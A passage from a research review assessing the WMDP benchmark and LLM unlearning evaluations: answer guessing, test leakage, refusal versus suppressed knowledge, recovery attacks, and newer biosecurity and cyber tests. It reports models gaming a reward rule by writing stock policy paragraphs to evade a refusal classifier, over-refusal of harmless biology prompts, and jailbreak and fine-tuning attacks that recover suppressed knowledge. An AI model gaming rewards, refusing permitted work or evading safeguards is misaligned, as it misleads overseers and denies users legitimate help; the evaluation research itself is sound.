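The evidence on guessing in the cybersecurity questions is much more limited. Sondej and Yang looked at 28 of them after a recovery test, which checks whether supposedly removed knowledge can still be recovered from a model. Accuracy had risen on 21 questions. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of those (52%), compared with one of the other seven (14%). Sondej and Yang suspect that some of the apparent recovery was guessing.

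That is plausible, but the sample is tiny. If answer length made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in the same direction would occur about 9% of the time. They also looked at length only after asking a language model to suggest patterns in the same data, which makes a chance finding more likely.

The cybersecurity set has a different problem with repetition. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found questions that asked for the same fact in slightly different words, and groups of questions built from one template. To get independent questions, they used automatic filters to remove such items from the biology and cybersecurity sets, which left 785 of 3,260 questions. The filters were deliberately aggressive, and Deeb and Roger say that most of the excluded questions were fine, so the count doesn't show that three-quarters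 of WMDP is redundant. Still, any repetition makes the usual standard errors too small, because they assume the questions are independent.

Chemistry has had even less scrutiny. Deeb and Roger left out all 408 chemistry questions, partly because the original study did no unlearning on them. We can't assume the biology figures hold for chemistry, since experts in another field wrote the chemistry questions. Giving a few models the answer options without the questions would be an easy first check for both subjects.

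### Do the forget texts contain the tested facts?

Most methods that report WMDP scores train on the forget texts released with the benchmark. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, checked how well those texts cover the tested material. They searched the texts for words of seven or more characters from each correct answer, excluding common words. At least one word matched for 92.9% of biology answers and 46.1% of cybersecurity answers.

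A matching word is weak evidence that the text teaches the fact. Hu and colleagues read the first five cybersecurity matches and judged four accidental. In one of those four, the shared word was "special", which the forget text used in an unrelated sentence. The fifth text taught a command similar to the one in the answer, but none of the five contained the answer itself.

From this they estimate that the forget texts actually contain the knowledge needed to answer 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. One match in five, applied to 46.1%, gives about 9%, so the estimate is slightly high. It is also very uncertain, because one match in five is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%, which would put the share of questions between almost none and a third. The search could also miss texts that cover a question if the key term was short or the text used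 different words.

They did not inspect the biology matches. Some of those must be accidental too, especially since the biology collection has more than 24,000 documents, while the cybersecurity collection they used has 1,000. Biology still likely has the closer fit, because only its forget set includes the questions' source papers.

The mismatch helps explain why methods differ so much on cybersecurity. SHRED trains a model to give less probability to the most surprising words in the forget texts, such as names and technical terms, and leaves its other predictions alone. On Zephyr-7B it lowered the cybersecurity score by only about 3 to 5 points, unless Hu and colleagues used settings that badly damaged general knowledge. RMU lowered it by 16 points. If the texts contain few of the answers, most of RMU's effect must come from a broader disruption of how the model handles the subject, rather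 than from erasing facts in those texts. The 881 questions that involve interpreting code or network packets also support this explanation, since many of their answers have to be worked out.

Unlearning for safety is partly meant to have a broad effect. Li and colleagues, who developed WMDP, withheld its questions from the unlearning methods because they wanted a method to remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge using only a limited sample of it. Hu and colleagues describe WMDP as assuming that models learned the tested knowledge from the forget texts, but Li and colleagues did not present it that way. Disruption this broad also affects harmless work, as RMU's poor results on the cybersecurity boundary questions showed. A small fall in the cybersecurity score doesn't prove that a method failed to remove what was in its forget set.

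### When the forget set comes from the test

Some researchers avoid the mismatch by building their forget sets from the questions. Deeb and Roger had GPT-4o turn each question and its answer into plain statements, and trained on those. Sondej and Yang had GPT-4.1 write three short sentences per question, and *RepSelect* (2026) does the same. *EvoMU* (2026), which searches automatically for better unlearning objectives, uses the WMDP biology questions themselves as its forget set and measures success by the fall in accuracy on WMDP biology.

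This is a sensible design for studying whether a method can remove particular facts, because the experimenter knows exactly which facts the model should lose. But a model could score at chance because it lost the tested facts, yet keep the rest of its hazardous biology knowledge. Sondej and Yang acknowledge that real protection would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts than WMDP contains. They also say that the existing forget texts are mostly benign, and that better ones would take experts a great deal of work and be risky to publish.

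Scores from the two designs aren't comparable. RMU never trained on the questions, so its 31.2% on biology is some evidence about hazardous knowledge beyond them, while the same score from *EvoMU* would be much weaker evidence.

### Have the questions leaked into training data?

WMDP has been public since March 2024, so newer models may have been trained on its questions and answers. Such training would raise a model's score before unlearning, and an unlearning method could then lower the score by removing the memorised answers but not the model's knowledge of the subject. It would also make data filtering look less effective, because a filtered model could recognise an answer without having learned the biology behind it.

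Leakage can't explain the older results, such as those for Zephyr-7B, which came out in 2023, before WMDP was published. It isn't needed to explain the guessing either, since Llama 3.3, the best of the three models at guessing, has a reported knowledge cutoff of December 2023.

For newer models, most of the evidence comes from other benchmarks. *Gaperon* (2025) traced many of MMLU's electrical engineering questions to an educational website that had posted them with answers and explanations, and whose pages were in OLMo-2's training data. A small OLMo-2 model scored 4.3 points higher on MMLU questions with an exact match in its training data, though those questions may also have been easier. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a more blatant case from November 2026. After answering one question from OpenBookQA, a science test, the base model ERNIE-5.5-Flash wrote out other test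 questions with their options and correct answers. It did the same with GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, and included the worked solutions.

These cases show that leakage of public tests is a real risk, but we can't tell from them how many models were trained on WMDP questions. Unlearning research may add to the problem. Sondej and Yang published their generated sentences in a public code repository, so a later model could learn the tested facts from them as plain statements. A search of its training data for the original questions might not find those statements.

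Researchers can check for leakage with the 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues kept private. The two models tested in 2024 did not do much better on the public questions than on the private ones. If a newer model did, leakage would be a likely reason, although 122 questions are too few to detect a gap of only a few points.

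## Does a low score mean the knowledge is gone?

A model that scores about 25% on WMDP may have lost the knowledge, but the score has three other possible explanations. The model may still store the knowledge but be unable to use it, which researchers call suppression. It may be refusing to answer. Or its output may have broken down, so that it writes nonsense or picks the same letter every time. For each pair of explanations, the table gives an observation that helps to tell them apart.

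| Explanations | What helps to separate them |
|---|---|
| Absent or suppressed | Further training on unrelated text often restores suppressed knowledge, but can't restore absent knowledge. |
| Absent or refusing | A model that only refuses still gives the right letters the highest probability. |
| Absent or broken down | An ignorant model writes normally and can answer from a passage that contains the answer. |
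| Suppressed or refusing | Letter probabilities are near chance under suppression and accurate under refusal. |
| Suppressed or broken down | A general breakdown also lowers scores on unrelated subjects. |
| Refusing or broken down | The written replies show which it is. |

A model can score low both because its knowledge is suppressed and because its output is broken. RMU, for instance, suppresses knowledge by disrupting how the model processes one subject, so the model's output on that subject may be broken while it still works on others.

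### When refusal looks like forgetting

Refusal is the easiest explanation for a low WMDP score to rule out, because the usual scoring ignores what the model writes. As described earlier, training a model to reply "I don't know" barely changed its WMDP biology score. On benchmarks that score written replies, refusals can lower the score even if the model still has the knowledge.

Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, show how misleading such a score can be. They used RWKU, the benchmark for unlearning facts about famous people, and trained small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to each question, and a rule gives each reply a reward. Training then makes a reply more or less likely according to its

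advantage = (its reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The researchers compared four reward rules and had a judge model label the replies to questions they had left out of training. The table gives median results over ten people for the 3-billion-parameter model under three of the rules. A reply can have more than one label.

| Rewarded behaviour | Change in RWKU forget score | Useful broader answer | Revealed facts about the person | Refused or avoided the topic |
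|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding listed words | −0.32 | 60% | 33% | 73% |
| Avoiding listed words without refusing | −0.22 | 95% | 45% | 33% |
| Refusing | −0.26 | 7% | 0% | 100% |

The second and third models' forget scores fell by similar amounts, yet one still revealed facts in nearly half its replies and the other refused or evaded every question. Under the fourth rule, a judge model rewarded useful answers about the broader topic. This also lowered the forget score, and the trained model gave a broader answer 98% of the time and revealed facts in 2% of its replies.

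Some models also learned to satisfy the rule without behaving as intended. A few that were penalised for refusing wrote stock paragraphs about AI policy instead, which the classifier used in training did not count as refusals. The study covers only small models and harmless facts, with one training run for each combination of person and rule, and it doesn't test whether the facts were still in the parameters. Its warning applies most directly to versions of WMDP that grade written answers.

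### Reading the model's internal states

Researchers can also look for knowledge in a model's activations using a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from those activations. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on models unlearned with RMU to identify the right answers to WMDP questions. They trained the probes on half the biology and cybersecurity questions, tested them on the other half, and tried every layer. The probes did only slightly better than chance. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that RMU does more than hide the knowledge superficially.

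If a probe can't find the answer in a model's activations, that is good evidence that the model isn't simply refusing, since a model that had worked out the answer and then declined to give it would probably still have some trace of it there. It is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a probe reads what the model computes while it processes a question, but the knowledge is stored in the parameters. In Zephyr-7B, RMU changed parameters in only three early layers. If the later layers receive scrambled activations, they may fail to retrieve facts that they still store, and a probe would find nothing.

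Li and colleagues concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes so few layers. They also applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the model that Zephyr-7B is built on, and its cybersecurity score recovered after further training on the cybersecurity forget set. That training could have retaught the model some answers, but the estimate described earlier suggests that the forget set covers only a small share of the tested facts. Most of the recovery therefore probably came from knowledge or skill that the model still had.

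The WMDP paper also reports an automated jailbreak on two hazardous requests. It made the original Yi-34B comply in fewer than 50 steps, whereas the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500. Two requests are too few to establish much, but the gibberish suggests that RMU disrupted the model's output, because a model that merely lacked the facts should have written something readable, even if it was wrong.

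### Recovery tests in WMDP++

Diamant and colleagues argue that a model has not truly unlearned information if any method can bring it back. WMDP++ therefore includes three recovery tests as well as the boundary questions. These tests change the prompt but not the model's parameters. The highest of the three scores is the model's worst-case score.

The table shows their biology results for Llama-3-8B. The fourth column is

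share of loss recovered = (worst-case score − score after unlearning) ÷ (original score − score after unlearning)

| Method | WMDP biology | Worst case | Share of loss recovered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.1% | – | – | 60.1% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 7% | 40.2% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 44% | 53.9% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 62% | 49.0% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 79% | 37.1% |
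| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 84% | 53.8% |

RMU and SimNPO differ by about one point on the ordinary test, which is within the range of chance, but their worst-case scores differ by 32 points. Diamant and colleagues conclude that RMU removes knowledge far more robustly.

The gap is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it appears, because RMU badly damaged this model. Its MMLU score fell by 20 points, and its score on MMLU's high-school and college biology questions fell from 74.7% to 37.9%. It answered only 26% of the boundary questions correctly. A model that can answer few biology questions of any kind may fail a recovery test whether or not it still stores the hazardous knowledge.

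SimNPO lowered the MMLU score even more than RMU did, yet most of that model's hazardous biology score came back, so general damage can't fully explain RMU's low score. But the two methods may damage a model in different ways, and changing the prompt may get around only one kind of damage. SimNPO's 60.1% is evidence that the knowledge was suppressed. RMU's 28.1% could mean that the knowledge is gone, that it is suppressed in a way these tests can't undo, or that the model has broken down.

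Diamant and colleagues trained a separate RMU version of Llama-3-8B for cybersecurity, and that model almost certainly broke down. It scored 26.57% on the ordinary test and on two of the three recovery tests. The SimNPO model also scored 26.57% on those two recovery tests. The scores most likely match because both models chose the same answer letter for nearly every question. The RMU model's MMLU score was 23.0%, slightly below chance.

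Zephyr-7B allows a fairer test of RMU because its MMLU score stayed at 57.6%. Its biology score rose only from 31.7% to a worst case of 36.4%, which looks like robust unlearning in a model that still works. But *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Jakub Łucki and colleagues in which a very small amount of training on retain-set text raised an RMU model's biology score from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it scored before unlearning.

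The WMDP++ worst-case score would not detect knowledge that further training can recover, because none of its tests trains the model. It also isn't always the highest score the study reports for a model. Zephyr-7B with SimNPO scored 45.6% on the ordinary biology test but had a worst-case score of 41.4%. A low worst-case score therefore means only that these three tests failed to recover the knowledge.

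### What real absence looks like

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data are the best available reference for absent knowledge. The filter removed most of the hazardous biology texts, so these models had much less knowledge to suppress. Their scores on hazardous biology stayed low even when the researchers trained them further on the WMDP biology forget set, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. They withstood more than ten times as much further training as models with earlier safeguards added after the main training.

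Training on harmless Wikipedia text is a cleaner test, because it should teach little or no hazardous biology. The models with circuit breaking, which suppresses knowledge after training, quickly regained their scores, while the filtered models' scores did not change. If the Wikipedia text had taught the answers, the filtered models should have improved too, so the circuit-broken models must have kept the knowledge.

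The filtered models also show what score to expect from a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge. Across four combinations of filters, they scored between 34% and 37% on the robust biology questions, which are harder to guess. With the answer options hidden, they scored between 24% and 27%. A model that scores in the mid-thirties on multiple-choice questions may therefore have very little hazardous knowledge.

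Giving a model a passage that contains the answer helps to show whether it lacks the knowledge or its ability to answer has been disrupted. An unlearned model that fails even with the passage has a problem beyond missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the abstract. Models trained on filtered data did well when they had the abstract, so the missing knowledge had not affected their ability to read about the subject. Models with circuit breaking often failed even when they had the abstract.

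This ability to use a supplied passage is a safety weakness. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and a supplied passage.

The filtered models' resistance to further training also has limits. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect finding good hazardous texts to be harder. A stronger recovery test might also succeed where theirs failed.

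Filtering also seems to work differently for behaviour than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. The filtering did not consistently make the models more resistant to further training. The researchers suspect that being rude or attempting a harmful request doesn't require precise knowledge, so a model can pick up the behaviour from many sources. If a harmful-request score rebounds after further training, that alone is little evidence that the model had kept hazardous knowledge.

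### When the test teaches the model

Recovery tests can also make successful unlearning look like failure. Feng and colleagues argue that a test may give the model the information it is meant to detect, or may teach the model to score better without that information.

Feng and colleagues' clearest experiment uses the fictitious authors from TOFU. They trained Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors. It then did significantly better on questions about the others, although it could not have known anything about them. The invented biographies must contain patterns that help a model guess. If an unlearned model had shown the same gain, researchers might have mistaken it for recovered knowledge.

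They also question a test that puts a specially chosen text before every WMDP question. They compare how much information the text can hold with how much it would take to specify 55% of the biology answers, roughly the accuracy that the test achieved:

capacity of the text ≈ 1,500 bits

information in the answers ≈ 1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

It is hard to see how the text could contain the answers, since earlier researchers had chosen it using fewer than ten questions. The text is long enough to contain them, because each answer is one of four options and so takes two bits, but its length doesn't show that it does.

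Feng and colleagues support the argument with an experiment on Llama-3.2-1B. They trained a copy of the model until it had memorised the WMDP biology test, chose a text that worked well on that copy, and gave the text to the original model. The original's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, although it had never undergone unlearning. The text may have carried information about the answers or made the model better at guessing. Llama 3.3 scored 54.7% on these questions without seeing them. Under either explanation, a 14-point gain does not prove that a model has hidden knowledge.

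O'Brien and colleagues found similar false alarms in their filtered models. Manipulating the models' activations raised multiple-choice scores surprisingly well, but did not work when the options were hidden. The researchers suspect that the models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions in general. Training filtered models on deliberately false biology texts also often raised the scores. False texts shouldn't teach correct facts, so the models had probably learned to exploit cues in the test.

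### How much of a recovered score is knowledge?

One way to check whether the knowledge remains is to ask for the same answers in another format. With the specially chosen text in place, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% on WMDP biology using letter probabilities, but 26.3% when they marked written answers. Much of the apparent recovery therefore didn't extend to writing, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because written answers are harder even for a model that knows the subject.

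The format can also change which unlearning method looks better. In another test by Feng and colleagues, with 100 questions from each subject, RMU and NPO both made it slightly harder to get the right letter from Zephyr-7B. When the model had to write the answer, RMU made the right answer harder to get in biology and cybersecurity, while NPO tended to make it easier to get than from the original model. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results in several formats, along with how much information a recovery test could have added.

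A small experiment posted on a forum in 2026 raised the WMDP biology scores of two unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B by intervening on their activations, then checked whether the models' written explanations supported their answers. Among answers that changed from wrong to right, the explanation supported the chosen option in 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for a variant of RMU. These rates should be compared with 63% and 60% for answers that were right both before and after the intervention. The samples were small, but they suggest that some of the recovered answers came from real knowledge and many did not.

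The same author trained unlearned models on arithmetic problems, which contain no biology. The RMU model's WMDP score rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%, while its MMLU score fell slightly. This suggests that RMU had suppressed the knowledge without removing it. Another model gained 28 points on WMDP but also 30 on MMLU, so the training had probably repaired general damage to the model's abilities.

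Ordinary conversation can have a similar effect. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) asked models to reconsider their answers to WMDP biology questions without saying whether the answers were right. The accuracy of one version of Llama-3-8B, unlearned with NPO and extra training on a retain set, rose from 25.4% to 52.8%. The original model's accuracy barely changed, from 66.9% to 65.5%. A request to reconsider contains no biology, so it can't have taught the model any facts. But it may have led the model to guess from the wording of the options, so some of the gain may not reflect knowledge.

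Pan and Wang also told models when an answer was wrong and ruled it out for the second attempt. Even a model that guesses would do well over two attempts:

25% + (75% × 1/3) = 50%

The NPO model reached 70.9%, well above that level, but the RMU model reached only 53.8%. Pan and Wang suggest that RMU's apparent robustness may be rigidity. An ignorant model should still be able to change its guess when asked, but in a version of the test that allowed the model to repeat an answer, the RMU model changed only 17.6% of its wrong answers after being told they were wrong, compared with 99.8% for the original model.

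The most convincing recovery test would use a filtered model as a control. Researchers would run the same test on the unlearned model and on one that never had the knowledge, then calculate

excess recovery = gain of the unlearned model − gain of the filtered model

Suppose a test raises the unlearned model's score from 27% to 55% and the filtered model's from 35% to 41%. The unlearned model gains 22 points more than the filtered one, and the other 6 points of its gain may come from what the test taught or from better guessing. Apart from the unlearning and the filtering, the two models should be as similar as possible, since a model that is better at learning or guessing would gain more anyway. O'Brien and colleagues have released matched models for biology, which make this comparison possible at those models' scale. Most unlearning papers use Zephyr-7B or Llama-3-8B, for which no filtered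 counterpart is available.

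## Which tests do developers use now that models score highly on WMDP?

Developers now rely more on tests of practical laboratory knowledge and on exercises in which a model carries out a task instead of picking an answer. Several still report WMDP scores, although the strongest models get about 90% of the biology questions right. Unlearning researchers mostly continue to use WMDP.

### How little room WMDP biology leaves

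GPT-4 scored 82.2% on WMDP's biology questions in 2024. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 90.0% for a model released in August 2026. Models improved a great deal between those dates, but the score rose by 7.8 points.

A table in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares four open-weight models and includes their scores on two harder tests, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT).

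| Model | WMDP biology | VCT | HPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 27.3% | 39.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 40.7% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 25.7% | 33.2% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 23.8% | 31.2% |

Each WMDP score has a margin of error of about two points, so the test can still separate Code World Model from the other three. It can't rank the top two, whose scores differ by about one question out of 1,273. Those two may still differ in biology knowledge, since gpt-oss-120b leads by 13 points on VCT, more than twice the standard error of that difference.

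Amazon's models show the same pattern. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nova 2.0 Lite and the older Nova 1.0 Pro both scored about 82% on WMDP biology, but 29% and 15% respectively on VCT.

When models answer nearly every question correctly, their ranking depends on a few errors, some of which may come from unclear questions or mistakes in the answer key. Grok 4.6 answered about 11 fewer questions correctly than its predecessor, Grok 4.5, which scored 90.9%. This small difference is no reason to think that the newer model knows less.

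The test can still register a large fall. A model that starts at 86.4% can drop 61.4 points before it reaches chance, whereas Zephyr-7B could drop only 38.7 in the original study. If unlearning lowered such a model's score to 31.2%, which was Zephyr-7B's score after RMU, it would get about 700 fewer questions right, a drop too large to be noise.

But the fall in WMDP score would be weak evidence that a model had lost knowledge WMDP never measured. If Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b both dropped from 86% to 30%, the scores wouldn't show whether gpt-oss-120b had also lost whatever put it ahead on VCT.

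### Newer tests of biology

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, is one of the fullest public accounts of the newer tests. Reflection is an American company, and Beam is its first open-weight model. It compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models on four knowledge tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation in Massachusetts:

- VCT asks how to carry out virology experiments and work out why they failed. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it tests proxy knowledge, as WMDP does. Several of WMDP's authors also worked on it.
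- HPCT asks similar practical questions about human pathogens that biosecurity experts chose because of their possible use in weapons.
- World-Class Biology presents research scenarios that call for rare specialist knowledge. The model writes its own answer.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory work and serves as background for the other three.

| Test | Text questions | Human reference | Open-weight models |
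|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 107 | 21.1%, the experts' score | Best: 56.4% |
| HPCT | 100 | 31%, above the experts' median | 48.3% to 61% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14%, above the mean for biologists with PhDs | Best: 47.9% |
| MBCT | 200 | 33%, above the experts' median | 43.2% to 59.3% |

The full VCT has 279 questions, but 172 of them need images and Reflection left those out.

### How exact-match scoring works

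A question in VCT, HPCT or MBCT lists between four and ten statements, and any number of them may be correct. The model has to choose all the correct ones and none of the others:

accuracy = questions with exactly the right statements chosen ÷ number of questions

Suppose a question about baking bread asks which of these statements are true:

- A: Yeast works faster in a warm kitchen than in a cold one.
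- B: Bread flour has less protein than cake flour.
- C: Salt slows yeast down.
- D: Steam in the oven delays the hardening of the crust.
- E: Dough rises because yeast gives off oxygen.

The right answer is A, C and D. A model that chooses only A and C gets no credit, and neither does one that chooses A, C, D and E.

Guessing rarely works under this rule. Each statement can be in or out, so a question with n statements has 2ⁿ possible answers, and a random guess is right with probability

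1 ÷ 2ⁿ

Random guessing would get 6.25% of questions right when each has four statements to judge, about 3% with five and about 0.1% with ten, compared with 25% on WMDP. Clues in the wording could still help a model guess on the newer tests, but it would get credit only if it judged every statement in a question correctly.

The rule also heavily penalizes partial knowledge. If someone judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will get 59% of five-statement questions right (0.9⁵) and 35% of ten-statement questions (0.9¹⁰).

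This helps explain why experts score so low. By the same arithmetic, with five statements per question, the experts' score of 21.1% corresponds to judging about 73% of statements correctly, and the best open-weight model's 56.4% corresponds to about 89%. The model is still well ahead, but the gap would look smaller if each statement counted separately.

Another weakness of the human references for HPCT and MBCT is that the experts and the models didn't take quite the same test. The experts answered only questions matched to their own fields, while the models answered all of them. This should favour the experts, which makes the models' lead more impressive.

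World-Class Biology uses free-response questions. Three judge models compare each answer with an expert's explanation and a list of required points and relevant errors, and each answer is marked correct or incorrect by majority vote. This format removes the clues that multiple-choice options provide, but the scores depend on how well the judge models understand specialist biology.

### How long the newer tests will last

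The newer tests leave more room for scores to rise than WMDP does, but they have few questions. VCT has only 107, which gives the best score a standard error of about 4.8 points. That is more than GLM-5.2's lead over Beam (56.4% against 52%). On HPCT, the top five models scored within one point of each other, so that test can't rank the leaders either.

Closed models have scored higher on some of these tests. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, an OpenAI model from June 2026 outscored every human expert on all four knowledge tests. The model scored about 68% on World-Class Biology, nine points higher than OpenAI's previous flagship. A SecureBio researcher had already said in a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, that many biology tests were "pretty much saturated".

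Scores from different documents can be hard to compare, even when the test has the same name. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on VCT, but xAI doesn't state which version or answer format it used. xAI describes a test that includes images, while Meta used 101 text questions from an earlier release. These scores therefore don't establish that Grok 4.6 is 11 points better than GLM-5.2.

Refusals cause a more serious problem. In another pre-release assessment, SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the HPCT and MBCT questions. On VCT, HPCT and MBCT, Reflection marks any response without exactly the right statements as wrong, so a model that refuses to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer.

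For World-Class Biology, Reflection also reports a corrected figure:

accuracy excluding refusals = correct answers ÷ (all answers − refusals)

Beam refused 4.9% of these questions, and the correction raised its score from 37.9% to 39.8%. The correction is less reliable when a model refuses often, because the questions it still answers may be easier or harder than the rest.

As with versions of WMDP that grade written answers, a fall in these scores after unlearning could therefore come from refusals alone.

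### Tests for agents

Knowledge tests don't show whether a model can carry out a long task. *ABC-Bench* (2026), also from SecureBio, tests whether AI agents can complete multi-step biology tasks on a computer, such as writing code for laboratory robots. It includes both harmless and dual-use tasks. SecureBio's other agent tests check whether agents can use protein-design software and reproduce published biological AI tools.

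Such tests are closer to real work, but a low score is harder to interpret. An agent may fail because it doesn't know the biology, writes faulty code or runs out of time. If a score fell after unlearning, researchers would need other tests to find out which of these caused the drop.

### BioTIER measures willingness

SecureBio's *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) covers which questions a model should decline to answer. It divides biology into three tiers and gives advice for each.

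| Tier | Prompts | Advice to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Leave the content out of training data and refuse it to everyone except vetted testers |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Answer verified scientists only |
| Related biology | 144 | Answer everyone |

A model meant for the general public should therefore refuse 398 prompts and answer 144. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote the prompts. Many of the harmless ones are simple questions about subjects such as virology and biosafety, deliberately written to be close to the boundary. The older refusal tests, such as HarmBench, cover biology as one subject among many and don't grade it by risk in this way.

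Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. A response counted as a refusal if a filter blocked it or if at least two of three judge models found that it didn't contain the substance of what the user had asked for. The share of high-risk prompts refused ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Models that refused more of the dangerous prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, while most models answered more than 98%. The unnecessary refusals were mostly on subjects near the boundary between harmless and dangerous. The increase in unnecessary refusals can be small, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the high-risk prompts rose from 45.5% in May 2026 to 73.5% in July, with almost no change on the harmless ones.

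Gemini's rise also shows that BioTIER doesn't measure knowledge. In May none of Gemini's refusals came from the filter around the model, and in July almost all of them did, but a filter can't remove knowledge from the model. Two other models' scores fell by 12 and 15 points over the same weeks, so BioTIER scores should be reported with the date of the test.

Beam's knowledge score is also a poor guide to how often it refuses. It had the highest HPCT score of the 13 models in Reflection's comparison, and the second-highest refusal rate on BioTIER's high-risk prompts, at 64.6%. Its weights are public, so someone could train it to stop refusing and still have the model with the highest HPCT score.

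These figures also depend on how responses are scored. Marshall and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b refused 47.1% of the high-risk prompts, but Reflection measured 61.3%. Reflection used different judge models, including gpt-oss-120b itself, and may have run the model with different settings. This 14-point gap is large enough to change the order of models in the middle of the table.

BioTIER's tiers could help developers decide what to filter out of training data or put in a forget set. Its score would be a poor way to check whether the knowledge was removed because, like the older refusal tests, it doesn't show whether an answer is correct. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to add a measure of accuracy.

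### What developers report

Developers state in safety frameworks what they intend to test, and they publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The table compares four system cards from 2026.

| Model | WMDP subjects reported | Other biology tests include | Other cybersecurity tests include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 2.0 Lite | Biology, chemistry | VCT, BioLP-Bench, ProtocolQA | CyberMetric, CTIBench, Cybench |
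| Meta Code World Model | All three | VCT, HPCT, MBCT, LAB-Bench | Cybench, Hack The Box machines |
| xAI Grok 4.6 | All three | VCT, LAB-Bench, BixBench | CyberGym, CVE-Bench, HackerBench |
| Reflection Beam | Chemistry | VCT, HPCT, World-Class Biology, ABC-Bench | 50 challenges from the security company Irregular |

Developers now use WMDP as one of the easier tests in a larger set. Krishna and colleagues use it to test recall of hazardous knowledge and use other tests for laboratory procedure. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, lists WMDP biology in its safety framework among the "preliminary evaluations" that come before more demanding ones, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) also lists WMDP as a benchmark to be kept consistent with expert consensus on biosecurity.

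Developers don't treat a high WMDP score as proof that a model is dangerous. xAI says Grok 4.6 stays below the company's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, even though it scores 90.0% on WMDP biology. The model card gives the scores but not the thresholds, so it doesn't show how close the model came to them.

A basic knowledge test would now reveal little about Anthropic's strongest models. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, explains that Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic now tests whether a model could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers.

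### Cybersecurity and chemistry

In cybersecurity, practical exercises have largely replaced multiple-choice questions. Many use the "capture the flag" format, where an agent must break into an isolated practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A computer can check the result, and the exercise harms nobody outside it. Biology has no equally cheap and safe way to test the whole task, which is probably why question-and-answer tests have lasted longer there.

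Fewer models score near the maximum on WMDP's cybersecurity questions than on its biology questions. The four models in Meta's tests scored between 61.4% and 70.5%, while xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 83.2% and Grok 4.6 scored 90.1%. A stronger objection to the cybersecurity questions is that scores may not predict what an agent can do. In Meta's tests, Llama 4 Maverick had the highest WMDP cybersecurity score but solved the fewest Cybench challenges, 7 out of 40. The model with the lowest WMDP score, gpt-oss-120b, solved the most, 11. The difference of four challenges could be chance, but these results don't support replacing the challenges with the questions.

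Developers have also needed harder exercises. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate was 59%, up from 27%, on CyScenarioBench, which consists of long attacks with several stages. Irregular's FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and most of its medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. Anthropic reports results for Claude Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and other tests.

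Chemistry tests have changed least. Reflection dropped WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions but kept the 408 on chemistry, and scored them by the probability the model gives each answer letter, as in the original study. The 13 models it tested scored between 58.6% and 78.2%. Reflection describes Beam's 62.4% as limited capability, though it is close to the 64.7% that GPT-4 scored in 2024. WMDP is the only chemistry test in Meta's report, since the other tests it lists for chemical and biological risk are all about biology. Amazon had experts build a test with images of 105 chemicals, but it doesn't separate what the model knows from whether it refuses when it should.

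### Few unlearning studies use the newer tests

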